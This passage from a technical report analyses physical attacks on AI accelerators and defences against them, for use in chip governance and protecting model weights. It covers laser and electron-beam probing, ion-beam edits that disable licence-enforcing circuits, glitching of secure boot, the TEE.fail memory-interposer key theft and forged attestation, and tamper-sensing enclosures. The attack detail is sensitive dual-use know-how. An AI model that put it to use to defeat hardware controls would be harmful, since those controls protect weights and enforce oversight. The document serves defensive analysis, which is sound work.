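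The wavelength of infrared light limits how much detail it can show. Amini and colleagues put the best optical resolution at about 200 nanometres, using a special lens pressed against the silicon. At Vera Rubin's average density, a square 200 nanometres wide contains about eight transistors, enough for two simple logic gates. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that optical tools can hardly distinguish individual gates at 7 nanometres and below, although it mentions a successful reading of 14-nanometre memory. Registers are somewhat easier targets, because a register bit typically takes twenty or more transistors and so covers more than one such square. An attacker who can compare images of known and unknown keys may also be able to use blurred ones. None of the optical key extractions described here was done on a chip made with a process close to 3 nanometres.

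An electron beam has a much finer resolution, around 1 nanometre, and Amini and colleagues found that it could read slow or static signals that were lost in noise with optical methods. They tested it on a 180-nanometre programmable chip, chosen partly because its structures were large. The method requires a vacuum chamber and the removal of almost all the silicon behind the transistors. Since that silicon helps to carry heat away, a chip that draws hundreds of watts could overheat under examination. However, the attacker might only need to run the security processor while it loads its key.

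### When power comes through the back

On most chips, including Vera Rubin's, the power and signal wires lie on the front, which leaves the back open to infrared light. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back to make more room for signals. Intel already sells chips built this way on its 18A process, according to *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026). TSMC's version, A16, should enter mass production in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026). TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that NVIDIA was considering A16 for a future generation called Feynman.

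*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) says that laser probing and photon-emission microscopy will no longer work on chips with metal on the back, because the metal blocks the light. The attacker can't simply strip the metal off, since the chip needs it for power. An electron beam also needs a clear path, and on the front more than ten layers of metal may be in the way. A focused ion beam can open a hole, but it is hard to find a place where the hole reaches the right wire without cutting others, which is the problem the paper studies.

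Chip makers have a strong reason to overcome these obstacles, because they have to find faults in their own products. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes new probes and preparation methods that let Intel locate faults in chips with power wires on the back. Ke, Tsai and Lin applied electron-beam probing to TSMC's A16 in *Die Level Fault Isolation* (2025). *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes using a heat camera to find a failing circuit on a 2-nanometre chip with backside power. Engineers at a conference also reported better images from cameras that detect longer infrared wavelengths, according to a summary in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026).

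Locating a faulty circuit is easier than reading a key, and these engineers have the design files and can run test patterns that a locked chip would block. Even so, laboratory suppliers will presumably sell the new tools to others. Backside power should make optical attacks harder for a few years, but a chip designer can't rely on it for the whole life of an accelerator, particularly if the owner can store the chip and wait.

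### Cutting and joining wires

The focused ion beam can also change a circuit. Its ions knock atoms out of the chip, which can cut a wire a fraction of a micrometre wide. With a suitable gas, the beam can deposit a thin line of metal that joins two wires. Chip designers use such edits to test a correction before paying for new manufacturing masks. An attacker might cut the signal that blocks a debugging port, connect a hidden wire to a point a probe can reach, or bypass the shield of fine wires over a sensitive circuit. On an accelerator with usage rules, the obvious target would be the signal that slows the chip when its licence expires.

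Lasers can sometimes produce the effect without a permanent edit. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) combines photon-emission microscopy with laser pulses to re-enable debugging on the RP2350, even though the chip's settings should forbid it. Unlike a cut wire, a fault of this kind has to be induced again each time the chip restarts.

The position of the rule-enforcing circuit strongly affects how hard it is to disable. Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor on the accelerator's main chip to be more secure, because signals that stay within the chip are much harder to modify, but they say this option would take the longest to deploy. To disable the processor there, an attacker has to find the right wires in the recovered design and reach them without damaging nearby wires or the rest of the package. On Vera Rubin, a mistake could ruin two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and the attacker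 has to refit the cooling afterwards.

Editing ten thousand chips with an ion beam is a manufacturing problem, because the beam works on one spot at a time, while the factory prints billions of features onto a die at once. The identical layout helps the attacker somewhat, since a machine can return to the same coordinates on every chip. But the attacker must still open, align, edit, test and close each chip, and small differences in thickness or warping can make a cut that succeeds on one chip fail on the next.

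If a simple edit takes eight hours on an ion-beam machine, including alignment, it costs $3,200 a chip at the rental price with an operator. Editing 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or ten machines running almost continuously for a year. A state could buy ten machines for several million dollars. Machine time is therefore no great obstacle to a simple edit, and most of the expense would come from failed chips and from the staff who open and reassemble the rest.

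If each edit takes an hour, an attacker who has to edit 1,000 separate circuits, as in Petrie's design for scattered authorisation checks, needs 1,000 hours and $200,000 of machine time per chip, even if nothing goes wrong. Ten thousand chips would occupy 1,250 machines for a year. Scattering the checks therefore protects the chip even against an attacker who never makes a mistake, unless the checks share a wire or a flaw that lets one edit disable them all.

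*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an inspector could recognise a chip altered during manufacture. One team imitated malicious changes by introducing small differences into the digital layouts of four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Another team photographed the real chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the layouts. The researchers found the results encouraging, but they missed some changes on the smallest chips. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, co-author Steffen Becker says that microscopes designed for chip images could improve the result, as would a clean room. The analysis needs only ordinary computers, according to the description of the researchers' talk *Unlocking Hardware Security* at an event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association.

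An inspector of AI accelerators would need the manufacturer's layout and would face transistors several generations smaller. Finding an ion-beam edit may not require such fine images, because the hole it leaves is much larger than a transistor. This method would destroy every chip examined, but sampling could still expose large-scale alteration. If an owner has altered one accelerator in ten and the inspector recognises every altered chip examined, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of revealing at least one. If only one in ten thousand is altered, a sample of that size will almost certainly include none.

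## Secure boot, attestation and memory encryption under physical attack

NVIDIA builds several defences into its data-centre GPUs that require neither an enclosure nor an inspector. The GPU checks its firmware at startup, gives remote customers evidence of what it is running, and encrypts the data it exchanges with other chips. These defences can stop many attackers who are limited to software, but someone with physical access to the GPU can attack the circuits that do the checking and the places where the keys are stored.

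### From a fixed key to an encrypted link

Secure boot begins with a value that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, usually a public key or its hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes). At start-up, a small program in permanent memory uses this value to check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The signature on an old release remains valid after someone finds a flaw in it, so an attacker could still load that release. Petrie and Aarne describe the remedy, called rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number.

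The GPU must then identify itself to the customer with an attestation report, which is backed by its fused identity key and lists hashes of the firmware and of selected settings. The customer's software compares these with the hashes NVIDIA publishes for a correct GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the customer's programs can run only after this comparison succeeds. Their white paper covers both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell.

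The GPU also depends on the CPU, which runs the GPU's driver inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that shields code and data from the machine's operator. For Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the TEE is Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The driver and the GPU agree on a session key and encrypt their traffic with it, because anyone can buy an analyser that records what crosses the connector. The cipher, AES-GCM, uses a number that changes with every message, so identical messages look different on the wire. Blackwell also encrypts traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted.

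Each step depends on the hardware in a different way:

| Step | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key or hash | Only the manufacturer's signature counts | Nobody can replace the value |
| Signature check | Only signed firmware starts | The chip computes the result correctly and acts on it |
| Rollback protection | Outdated firmware doesn't start | Nobody can lower the stored version number |
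| Identity key | No other device can sign as this chip | Nobody can read the key |
| Attestation report | The chip started with the listed firmware and settings | The measurements are correct and the signing key is secret |
| Encrypted links | Nobody can read data between chips or alter it unnoticed | The session key is secret at both ends |

Attackers can sometimes break one of these assumptions through software alone, without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A flaw in firmware decryption let the researchers run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then exploited weak access control in the circuit that manages the fuses to read a secret seed. AMD derives the chip's attestation key from this seed and the firmware's version numbers, so anyone with the seed can make an outdated machine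 look fully updated.

### Disturbing the signature check

A well-designed digital signature is practically impossible to forge, but an attacker can instead disturb the processor's decision to continue or stop after checking it. Transistors switch more slowly when their supply voltage drops, so with a very brief dip at the right moment, a signal may arrive too late and the processor may skip an instruction or store a wrong value. A laser pulse can have a similar effect on one spot of the chip, because light frees electric charge in silicon and can briefly switch a transistor. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to replace the firmware and then apply a voltage glitch during the signature check.

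These faults rarely work the first time, but on an unprotected chip the attacker only has to restart the chip after a failed try. Suppose one try in 10,000 succeeds. At one try a second, the attacker needs just under three hours on average. If each restart takes a minute, the average rises to about a week, so even a forced delay after a failed start helps the defender.

Designers can also have the chip repeat the check after a random delay. If the attacker needs two independent faults, the chance falls to one in 100 million, or about three years of tries at one a second. In practice, one disturbance may upset both checks, and attackers improve their timing. Designers can also represent "valid" by a long pattern of bits, so that a single wrong bit can't turn a rejection into an acceptance. Sensors can reset the chip when the voltage, clock signal or light level is abnormal.

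The RP2350, the microcontroller in Raspberry Pi's contest, had several such protections, but contestants got past them. One used a laser pulse to make the chip check the signature on one piece of code and run another. NVIDIA's security processors may have better protections than a cheap microcontroller, but outsiders can't easily tell. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that researchers have difficulty understanding the architecture and security of the company's confidential computing.

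Faults at start-up are especially useful to an attacker who needs thousands of chips. Finding the right moment may take months, but a small circuit on each board can then repeat the disturbance at every start. Console modders sold add-ons of this kind for Microsoft's Xbox 360 after a hacker published a glitching attack in 2011. If an accelerator had a similar weakness, the cost per chip could be far below the $3,200 estimated earlier for an ion-beam edit. The start-up program is in permanent memory, so the manufacturer couldn't fix it with an update.

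If the chip hashes its firmware before running it, the altered version will show up in the attestation report, so a covert adversary must also disturb the measurement or steal the signing key. An overt adversary who only wants to remove a usage rule can skip this step because they don't need a valid report.

### Reading patterns in encrypted memory

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection. Memory attacks matter for GPUs because the driver keeps its secrets in the CPU's memory, which in most servers is on modules that plug into the motherboard. Intel and AMD encrypt this memory, but in October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can still extract keys from it.

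Their tool was an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets other equipment record the signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and assembled theirs with tweezers and soldering irons. Their attack was the first of its kind on DDR5, the memory in recent servers. The interposer gave access to only one memory channel out of 16 or more, so the team altered the operating system to place the data they wanted there. A server's owner already has the control needed to do this, but an outside thief would first have to take over the operating system.

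The weakness lies in the type of encryption. Intel's TDX uses AES-XTS, which turns the plaintext P at memory address a into ciphertext C with a key K:

C = E(K, a, P)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. An observer can recognise a repeated value without being able to decrypt it. Nertney and Mandakolathur call such repetition "unacceptable" on the link between CPU and GPU, which is why NVIDIA's links use a changing number.

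Chuang and colleagues used the repetition to steal the key with which an Intel processor vouches for itself. Whenever the processor's software signs something, it picks a new secret number k. It processes k in small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table whose contents aren't secret. By matching ciphertexts, the team could tell which entries the software had looked up, and so reconstructed k. One signature is enough, because in this signature scheme (ECDSA) anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d:

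d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number.

The machine the team attacked had all of Intel's updates and the fully trusted status "UpToDate". With that machine's key, an attacker can sign attestation reports for software running unprotected on any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to these chips that hides ciphertext from the software managing the virtual machine, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus.

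Better protection for the attestation keys wouldn't solve the whole problem. On Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, the team took a key directly from the application without attacking Intel's signing software. That key gave access to a master key shared by the entire network.

Two related attacks on the older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a month earlier. WireTap only observes memory traffic. In Battering RAM, the interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and write protected data. Intel (2025) recommends an integrity check, available on its newer server processors, against this kind of manipulation. The check cannot detect passive attacks such as WireTap, because they do not alter the data.

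### What broke on the GPU, and what didn't

TEE.fail exploited the way a customer checks the CPU and GPU together, without breaking the GPU itself. The attackers extracted no GPU key, bypassed no GPU firmware check and read neither the HBM nor the encrypted links.

Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that NVIDIA's attestation report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore obtain a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and present it as their own. Protected software on the CPU would normally prevent this, but an attacker who forges the CPU's report can make unprotected software appear protected. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this attack with dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TEEs. A programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation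 while running without protection. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

A forged attestation report can be as bad for model weights as a compromised GPU. A developer who runs a model on someone else's servers can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. With a forged report, a thief could have that key sent to an ordinary computer without opening a GPU package. NVIDIA could stop attackers from borrowing GPU reports by tying each report to one virtual machine. But an attacker with a forged CPU report could still run the driver without protection and read everything it exchanges with a real GPU.

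Borrowed reports could also fool a treaty inspector. A register of chips would help a little, since it would show when the same GPU appears to be in two places.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the findings. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it has no plans for a fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its memory encryption doesn't cover such attacks, a limit it had already published in 2021.

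Cost is a large part of the reason. An early version of Intel's technology for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes. A server may need a terabyte or more. Intel told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would involve "significant trade-offs" in the total cost of ownership. It also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption engine in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for better hardware.

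NVIDIA's position is less clear. The white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope but includes "basic physical attacks". One of its goals is to prevent interposers on PCIe, the usual connection between CPU and GPU, and on DDR memory from leaking data or code. An interposer costing less than $1,000 surely counts as basic. NVIDIA's encryption protects data on PCIe, but protecting DDR memory depends on CPU makers, who never promised to stop interposers from leaking data. After the attack, NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.

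Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible in a large cloud provider's data centre, with guards and vetted staff. Some risk remains even there, since Goodin reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. But many customers buy this technology because they don't want to trust whoever runs the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly the threat these products should address. On its product page, NVIDIA promotes confidential computing for AI models on customers' own premises and promises to keep "the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary". That promise is hard to keep if the provider has basic soldering tools and enough time alone with the server.

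Some services now accept only processors on an approved list or check that a server is in a known cloud data centre. Secret Network stopped admitting new operators. These measures work if the trusted party controls the building, as when a developer rents servers from a cloud provider it has vetted. They do not stop a company or state from tampering with accelerators in its own data centre, because the accelerators are already in their expected location.

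Programmers can also make the plaintext vary. Chuang and colleagues suggest adding a 64-bit counter with a random starting value to every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. This doubles the memory the data uses, which is acceptable for keys but probably not for large amounts of data.

### Vera Rubin and the gaps in the SL5 draft

With the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA extends the trusted execution environment from single devices to the whole rack. A customer can check firmware, drivers and workload across the rack against reference values. VentureBeat writes that the rack "encrypts every bus", but NVIDIA's own list of encrypted links omits HBM. NVIDIA does say that the system protects GPU memory, though that may only mean restricting access, as on the H100.

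Leaving HBM unencrypted is less risky than leaving a memory module unencrypted, because inserting a board between the die and the HBM is harder than inserting one under a module. NVIDIA considers memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers, but a laboratory with GPUs to spare can still open the package.

TEE.fail's results for Intel and AMD don't automatically apply to Vera Rubin, which uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPU, but Vera's main memory is also on replaceable modules. If the CPU encrypts that memory deterministically, an interposer might exploit the same weakness. It would have to be a different interposer from the one in TEE.fail, because Vera uses another type of memory (LPDDR5X).

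Thiergart and colleagues had Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin, in mind when they wrote their SL5 draft. They object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. They want the accelerator itself to deny the CPU access to sensitive memory, even if an attacker fully controls the CPU. Vera Rubin puts the CPU and GPU in a single trusted domain, which makes them easier to check together but probably doesn't remove the dependence on the CPU.

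The draft also criticises commercial products for leaving physical attacks out of their threat models and for lacking protection against what it calls composition attacks. In these, a compromised CPU makes the accelerator perform a series of individually permitted operations that together leak the weights. Signature checks don't help, because every operation carries a valid signature. Firmware can prevent this by enforcing an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on the CPU. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check in advance that these can't leak data.

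Before accepting a delivery, buyers would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the CPU can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests can reveal a missing feature, but passing them doesn't mean the signature check will survive a voltage glitch. The draft also overstates the security of fused keys by calling them an "unforgeable identity". IOActive's ion-beam images and the software attack on AMD's fuses suggest that a determined attacker may be able to copy that identity.

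### Low cost, no sensors

These protections cost the owner of an accelerator little. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, and found minimal overhead when running the language model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs. On a $30,000 accelerator, a 2% loss is worth about $600. Secure boot takes no computing time once the chip is running, and the circuits are already in the chip.

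Secure boot prevents an intruder on the network from simply installing altered firmware, and link encryption prevents a technician with a bus analyser from reading the weights in transit. With attestation, an ordinary computer can't pass for a protected GPU unless someone first steals a key or finds a flaw. If a rule is in signed firmware, an owner who wants to remove it from 10,000 accelerators can't just download a modified driver and may have to work on every board.

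Secure boot, attestation and memory encryption do not detect that someone has removed the cooler, thinned the silicon or aimed a laser at it. Optical probing can reveal a key in use without breaking any encryption. The result of a signature check is an electrical signal, which an attacker can cut, bypass or disturb. If a chip is designed to stop when its licence expires, an attacker who cannot forge a new licence can still try to make the chip keep running without one. Unless a failed attempt damages the chip, the attacker can restart it and try again.

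## Enclosures that sense an intrusion

A sensing enclosure can respond while someone is still cutting into it. Its sensors monitor the wall and the space inside, and if a reading is abnormal, a circuit erases the keys or disables the chip. The modules that protect banks' keys are small and run fairly cool, whereas an accelerator gives off about as much heat as a hair dryer and needs fast data links to neighbouring chips.

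### Mesh, threshold and battery

Most designs start with a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth to cover the device's entire surface. Its lines are so close together that a drill can hardly get through without touching one. A circuit inside keeps measuring the mesh's resistance. Cutting a line stops the current, while pressing two lines together creates a short circuit that lowers the resistance. Petrie and Aarne also describe meshes that use capacitance, the ability to hold electric charge, which changes when a tool disturbs the conductor.

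An attacker can try to route the current around part of the mesh and then cut through that part. Bypassing 1% of the line lowers its resistance by about 1%, so the alarm threshold has to be tighter than that. Heat makes this difficult because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, or about 24% between 20 and 80 °C. A fixed threshold loose enough to tolerate this would let an attacker bypass almost a fifth of the line on a hot chip. Designers can correct for the temperature or compare two neighbouring lines that warm up together. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early version of the flexHEG proposal, lists the calibration of tamper sensors at GPU temperatures among the problems to solve before existing enclosures can protect GPUs.

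Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A memory chip keeps its contents longer without power when it is very cold, so a sudden drop in temperature may mean someone is trying to preserve a key. Radiation may come from an X-ray machine, and light may come from an open case or a laser. Voltage sensors detect the brief dips that can disrupt a signature check. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent the response by disabling a single circuit.

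Intrusion sensing has to work while the device is unplugged. Otherwise a thief could take an accelerator out of its rack, cut the mesh, tamper with the hardware inside, repair the mesh and restore the power, and the sensors would then measure the expected resistance. A battery keeps the sensors running, and in the flexHEG design its failure also triggers the tamper response, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting for it to run down. Entrust's Solo XC lacks this protection because it can respond to a missing battery only when mains power returns.

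Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that the battery is the weak part of the design. It adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. It also supplies too little power for very sensitive measurements. A 3 watt-hour battery that has to last five years, for example, can supply an average of only 68 microwatts. Obermaier and Immler prefer enclosures whose own random variations produce the key, because these need no battery.

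Their objection about power is weaker for AI accelerators. A server tray has room for a much larger battery than a payment terminal, and mains power will supply the enclosure for most of the accelerator's life. Storage and shipping remain a problem because an accelerator may spend months in a warehouse, where a flat battery would set off the response. Putting the battery outside the enclosure would let staff replace it, but a careless replacement could also set off the response.

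### What Level 4 demands

The US government certifies cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3, a standard with four levels of physical security. Utimaco (2021), a maker of such modules, gives the levels for the previous version, FIPS 140-2, and AMD's white paper *Physical Security* describes what changed at the top two levels.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment |
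| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence |
| 3 | Detection and response for covers and doors; individually identifiable seals; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests showing that these do no harm |
| 4 | Detection and response for the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against deliberately induced faults |

A switch under the lid may be enough for Level 3, but Level 4 also requires protection against drilling through the side. IBM sold versions of its 4758, a cryptographic module on a card that plugs into a server, at both levels. Model 2, which had a conductive mesh, reached Level 4, while Model 23, which relied mainly on a contact under the lid, reached Level 3.

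When a module at either level detects tampering, it must immediately erase its unprotected secrets. The standard doesn't require it to stop computing permanently, so an accelerator could be certified at Level 4 and still be useful to a smuggler after losing its keys. For flexHEG, the interim report therefore suggests a modified version of the certification process. It would presumably have to test whether the chip can still run after an attack, and whether the enclosure can withstand attacks by a state laboratory.

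### The IBM and Private Machines modules

The 4758 was the first product to reach the top level of the original standard, FIPS 140-1, according to Tech Monitor. IBM said the 4758 erased its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat. IBM has kept the basic approach in its later modules. The 4769 reached Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2, according to NIST's *Certificate #4079*. NIST has since moved that certificate to its historical list as part of a scheduled phase-out, which doesn't imply that anyone found a flaw. In its security policy for the newer 4770, IBM (2023) claims Level 4 in every area that applies.

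The ENFORCER SRX1, made by Private Machines, is closer to an AI server. According to HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines*, it is the first cloud-ready server to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, and outsiders can't get at its data or computation even with physical access. The SRX1 is the best precedent for an accelerator enclosure because it shows that a Level 4 boundary can surround a complete server. But neither IBM nor Private Machines has published much about its tamper protection, so it is hard to judge how well the server's cooling would scale to a tray of GPUs.

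Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the maximum rating on sale in 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them. They note that an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, had been broken. Researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from it by sending permitted commands in combinations that its programmers hadn't foreseen. They didn't cut the mesh, so the sensors had nothing to detect. The attack shows that even a perfect enclosure can't protect a key if the software inside can be made to release it. It reveals very little about how well the enclosure resists physical attack, though it is sometimes cited as proof that Level 4 enclosures fail.

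*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence on the enclosure itself. It cites an analysis by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, who judged the IBM 4758's physical protection to be good. It also cites Drimer and colleagues, who used needles to bypass the tamper protection of two payment terminals and capture card details and PINs. The terminals were much cheaper than IBM's modules, but their makers had also intended them to resist probing. Staat and colleagues knew of no successful real-world attack on the best modules, though a state that had found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

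### A radio fingerprint of a server

A mesh is awkward to extend to a whole server. IBM's modules need elaborate manufacturing and intensive quality control, and a technician can't reseal a mesh after opening it. Staat and colleagues tested an alternative in which two antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel between them. The waves bounce off every surface, so a metal object that enters the case slightly changes the signal at the receiving antenna.

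The system records a reference when the case is closed and compares later readings with it. If b is the strength of the signal at one frequency in the reference and a is its strength now, the difference between them is:

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

The result is 0 if nothing has changed and close to 1 if the two strengths are very different. A 10% increase gives about 0.0045. The system averages d over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and raises the alarm if the average passes a threshold.

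The team began with an empty aluminium box 60 centimetres long. A robot lowered medical needles through holes in the lid, and the radio reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they were at least 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a working Dell server, because its fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. The robot could reach the interior through 170 holes in the server's lid, but the main test used only the 117 above the area that the antennas covered well. For ten days the robot inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres, while the processors switched between idle and full load.

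The laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. Neither system raised a false alarm, but the researchers had set the thresholds so that no normal reading from the test would trigger one. The result therefore doesn't predict how many false alarms a data centre would have in a year. The test also didn't cover the cold, humidity and jolts of shipping.

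The radio may also detect very little within about a quarter of a wavelength of the case, which is 0.8 to 3.7 centimetres at these frequencies. The server's circuit board lies near the bottom, so Staat and colleagues warn that someone might probe its underside without triggering an alarm. They also suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect than a metal one. However, their robot used ready-made holes, while a real attacker would have to drill into a running server.

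For accelerators, the radio's main advantage is that a technician can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference. An attacker could also open the case, add a probe and record a reference that includes it, unless only a trusted party can authorise new references.

Designers can also combine several kinds of sensor. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype for battlefield devices in which a trained model interprets the readings. The prototype could recognise two normal environments, sheltered and exposed, and four types of physical attack. To reduce false alarms, it responds in stages that it can recover from. A mild first response makes sense when a sensor is often wrong, but it gives a real attacker more time.

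### Time to detect, time to respond

An alarm has to arrive before the attacker reaches whatever it protects. Li and Woods (2026), in *Hardware Security 1*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, divide physical security into five stages: deter, detect, alarm, delay and respond. For an enclosure, the condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < time to reach the target

All three times depend on the design. Suppose the radio can detect a needle once it is 16 millimetres inside, as in the empty box, and the target is 40 millimetres inside. At 10 millimetres a second, the needle covers the remaining distance in 2.4 seconds. The laboratory instrument takes 0.25 seconds for a reading and the prototype averages ten readings, so the alarm would come after 2.5 seconds, just too late even with an instant response. At 100 millimetres a second, the needle would arrive in 0.24 seconds, before the instrument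 had finished one reading. Staat and colleagues hadn't optimised their system for speed, so a product could be much faster.

Petrie and Aarne expect active sensing to react within milliseconds. In one millisecond, the faster needle moves only a tenth of a millimetre. Checking a mesh a thousand times a second takes more energy than checking it once a second, so a small battery weakens security by limiting how often the mesh can be checked. A design could save energy by checking less often when the accelerator is unplugged, but that is when a thief has the most freedom to work quickly.

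Speed matters even though reading a key with a laser microscope takes far longer than a few seconds, because an attacker would probably go for the response circuit first. If they can cut the wire that carries the alarm, or the battery's connection to the circuit that acts on the alarm, they can take as long as they like to read the key. Designers can delay the attacker by placing these parts as far from the wall as possible and burying them in hard material. Independent response circuits in different places help more, because the attacker then has to disable all of them at almost the same time.

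The response also needs time and energy. Erasing a short key takes very little, but damaging a large processor may take more. A sensor fast enough to protect a key might therefore be too slow to protect an accelerator's computing power from an attacker using the same tool.

### Getting heat through the wall

An NVIDIA Blackwell B200 can draw 1,200 watts, nearly all of which leaves as heat, whereas the PCIe slot that holds an IBM module supplies at most 75 watts. Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the enclosure's boundary: between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, or around both, in which case air, liquid or heat has to cross the boundary somewhere else.

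**A thin layer under the cold plate.** This option keeps the protected space small and leaves the normal cooling system outside. The layer must conduct heat extremely well, because everything the chip gives off passes through it. The temperature difference across a layer is:

ΔT = qL / k

where q is the heat flow per square metre, L the thickness and k the material's thermal conductivity. The flexHEG interim report applies this to a copper wall 2 centimetres thick over a single 820-square-millimetre die that gives off 700 watts. The copper adds about 42 °C, so the die would reach 62 °C if the outside of the wall stayed at 20 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, as in the Vera Rubin rack, the same die would reach at least 87 °C, before counting the resistance of the cold plate.

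We can use the same formula to estimate which materials could work. If 1,200 watts spread evenly over two dies of 800 square millimetres each, the heat flow is 750,000 watts per square metre. Each layer below is 0.1 millimetres thick, and the conductivities are typical values.

| Material | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic film | 0.2 | 375 °C |
| Silicon | 150 | 0.5 °C |
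| Copper | 400 | 0.2 °C |

A mesh on ordinary plastic film would make the chip overheat, while one on silicon would add almost no thermal resistance beyond that of the joint between the mesh and the chip.

AMD plans to sell a product that uses silicon in this way. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company will bond a second die, which contains sensors, over the whole back of its processor. If someone removes or tampers with this die, the chip won't start. The chips also have two kinds of glitch detector, which can recognise disturbances on two power supplies at once. AMD expects to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

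These Versal chips are for defence, infrastructure, networking and finance, not for training large models. The biggest can do up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's capacity. But the approach blocks laboratories' preferred route for optical probing, and it should work without a battery against attacks that need the chip to run. It probably won't protect secrets that a laboratory can read from a chip that isn't running, such as the antifuse bits that IOActive imaged with an ion beam. An attacker might also try to build a circuit that imitates the missing die's signals.

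**Porous metal baffles.** If the boundary also encloses the cooler, air-cooled accelerators need large openings. Removing 1,200 watts of heat with air that warms by 20 °C takes about 50 litres of air a second. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam with no straight path to the inside. A radio inside could measure the foam's particular shape and detect any change to it. Both ideas are unproven. Staat and colleagues didn't test foam, and the fans would add noise to the signal. The foam would also resist the airflow and might collect dust.

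Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove 1,200 watts at a flow of 1.7 litres a minute, which fits through a pipe 6 millimetres wide. The pipe is still six times as wide as the needle in the radio test. A sharp bend in it would stop a straight probe but not a flexible one, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer that lets the liquid through. In a cooling system with tiny channels, this layer would have to stay clean for years.

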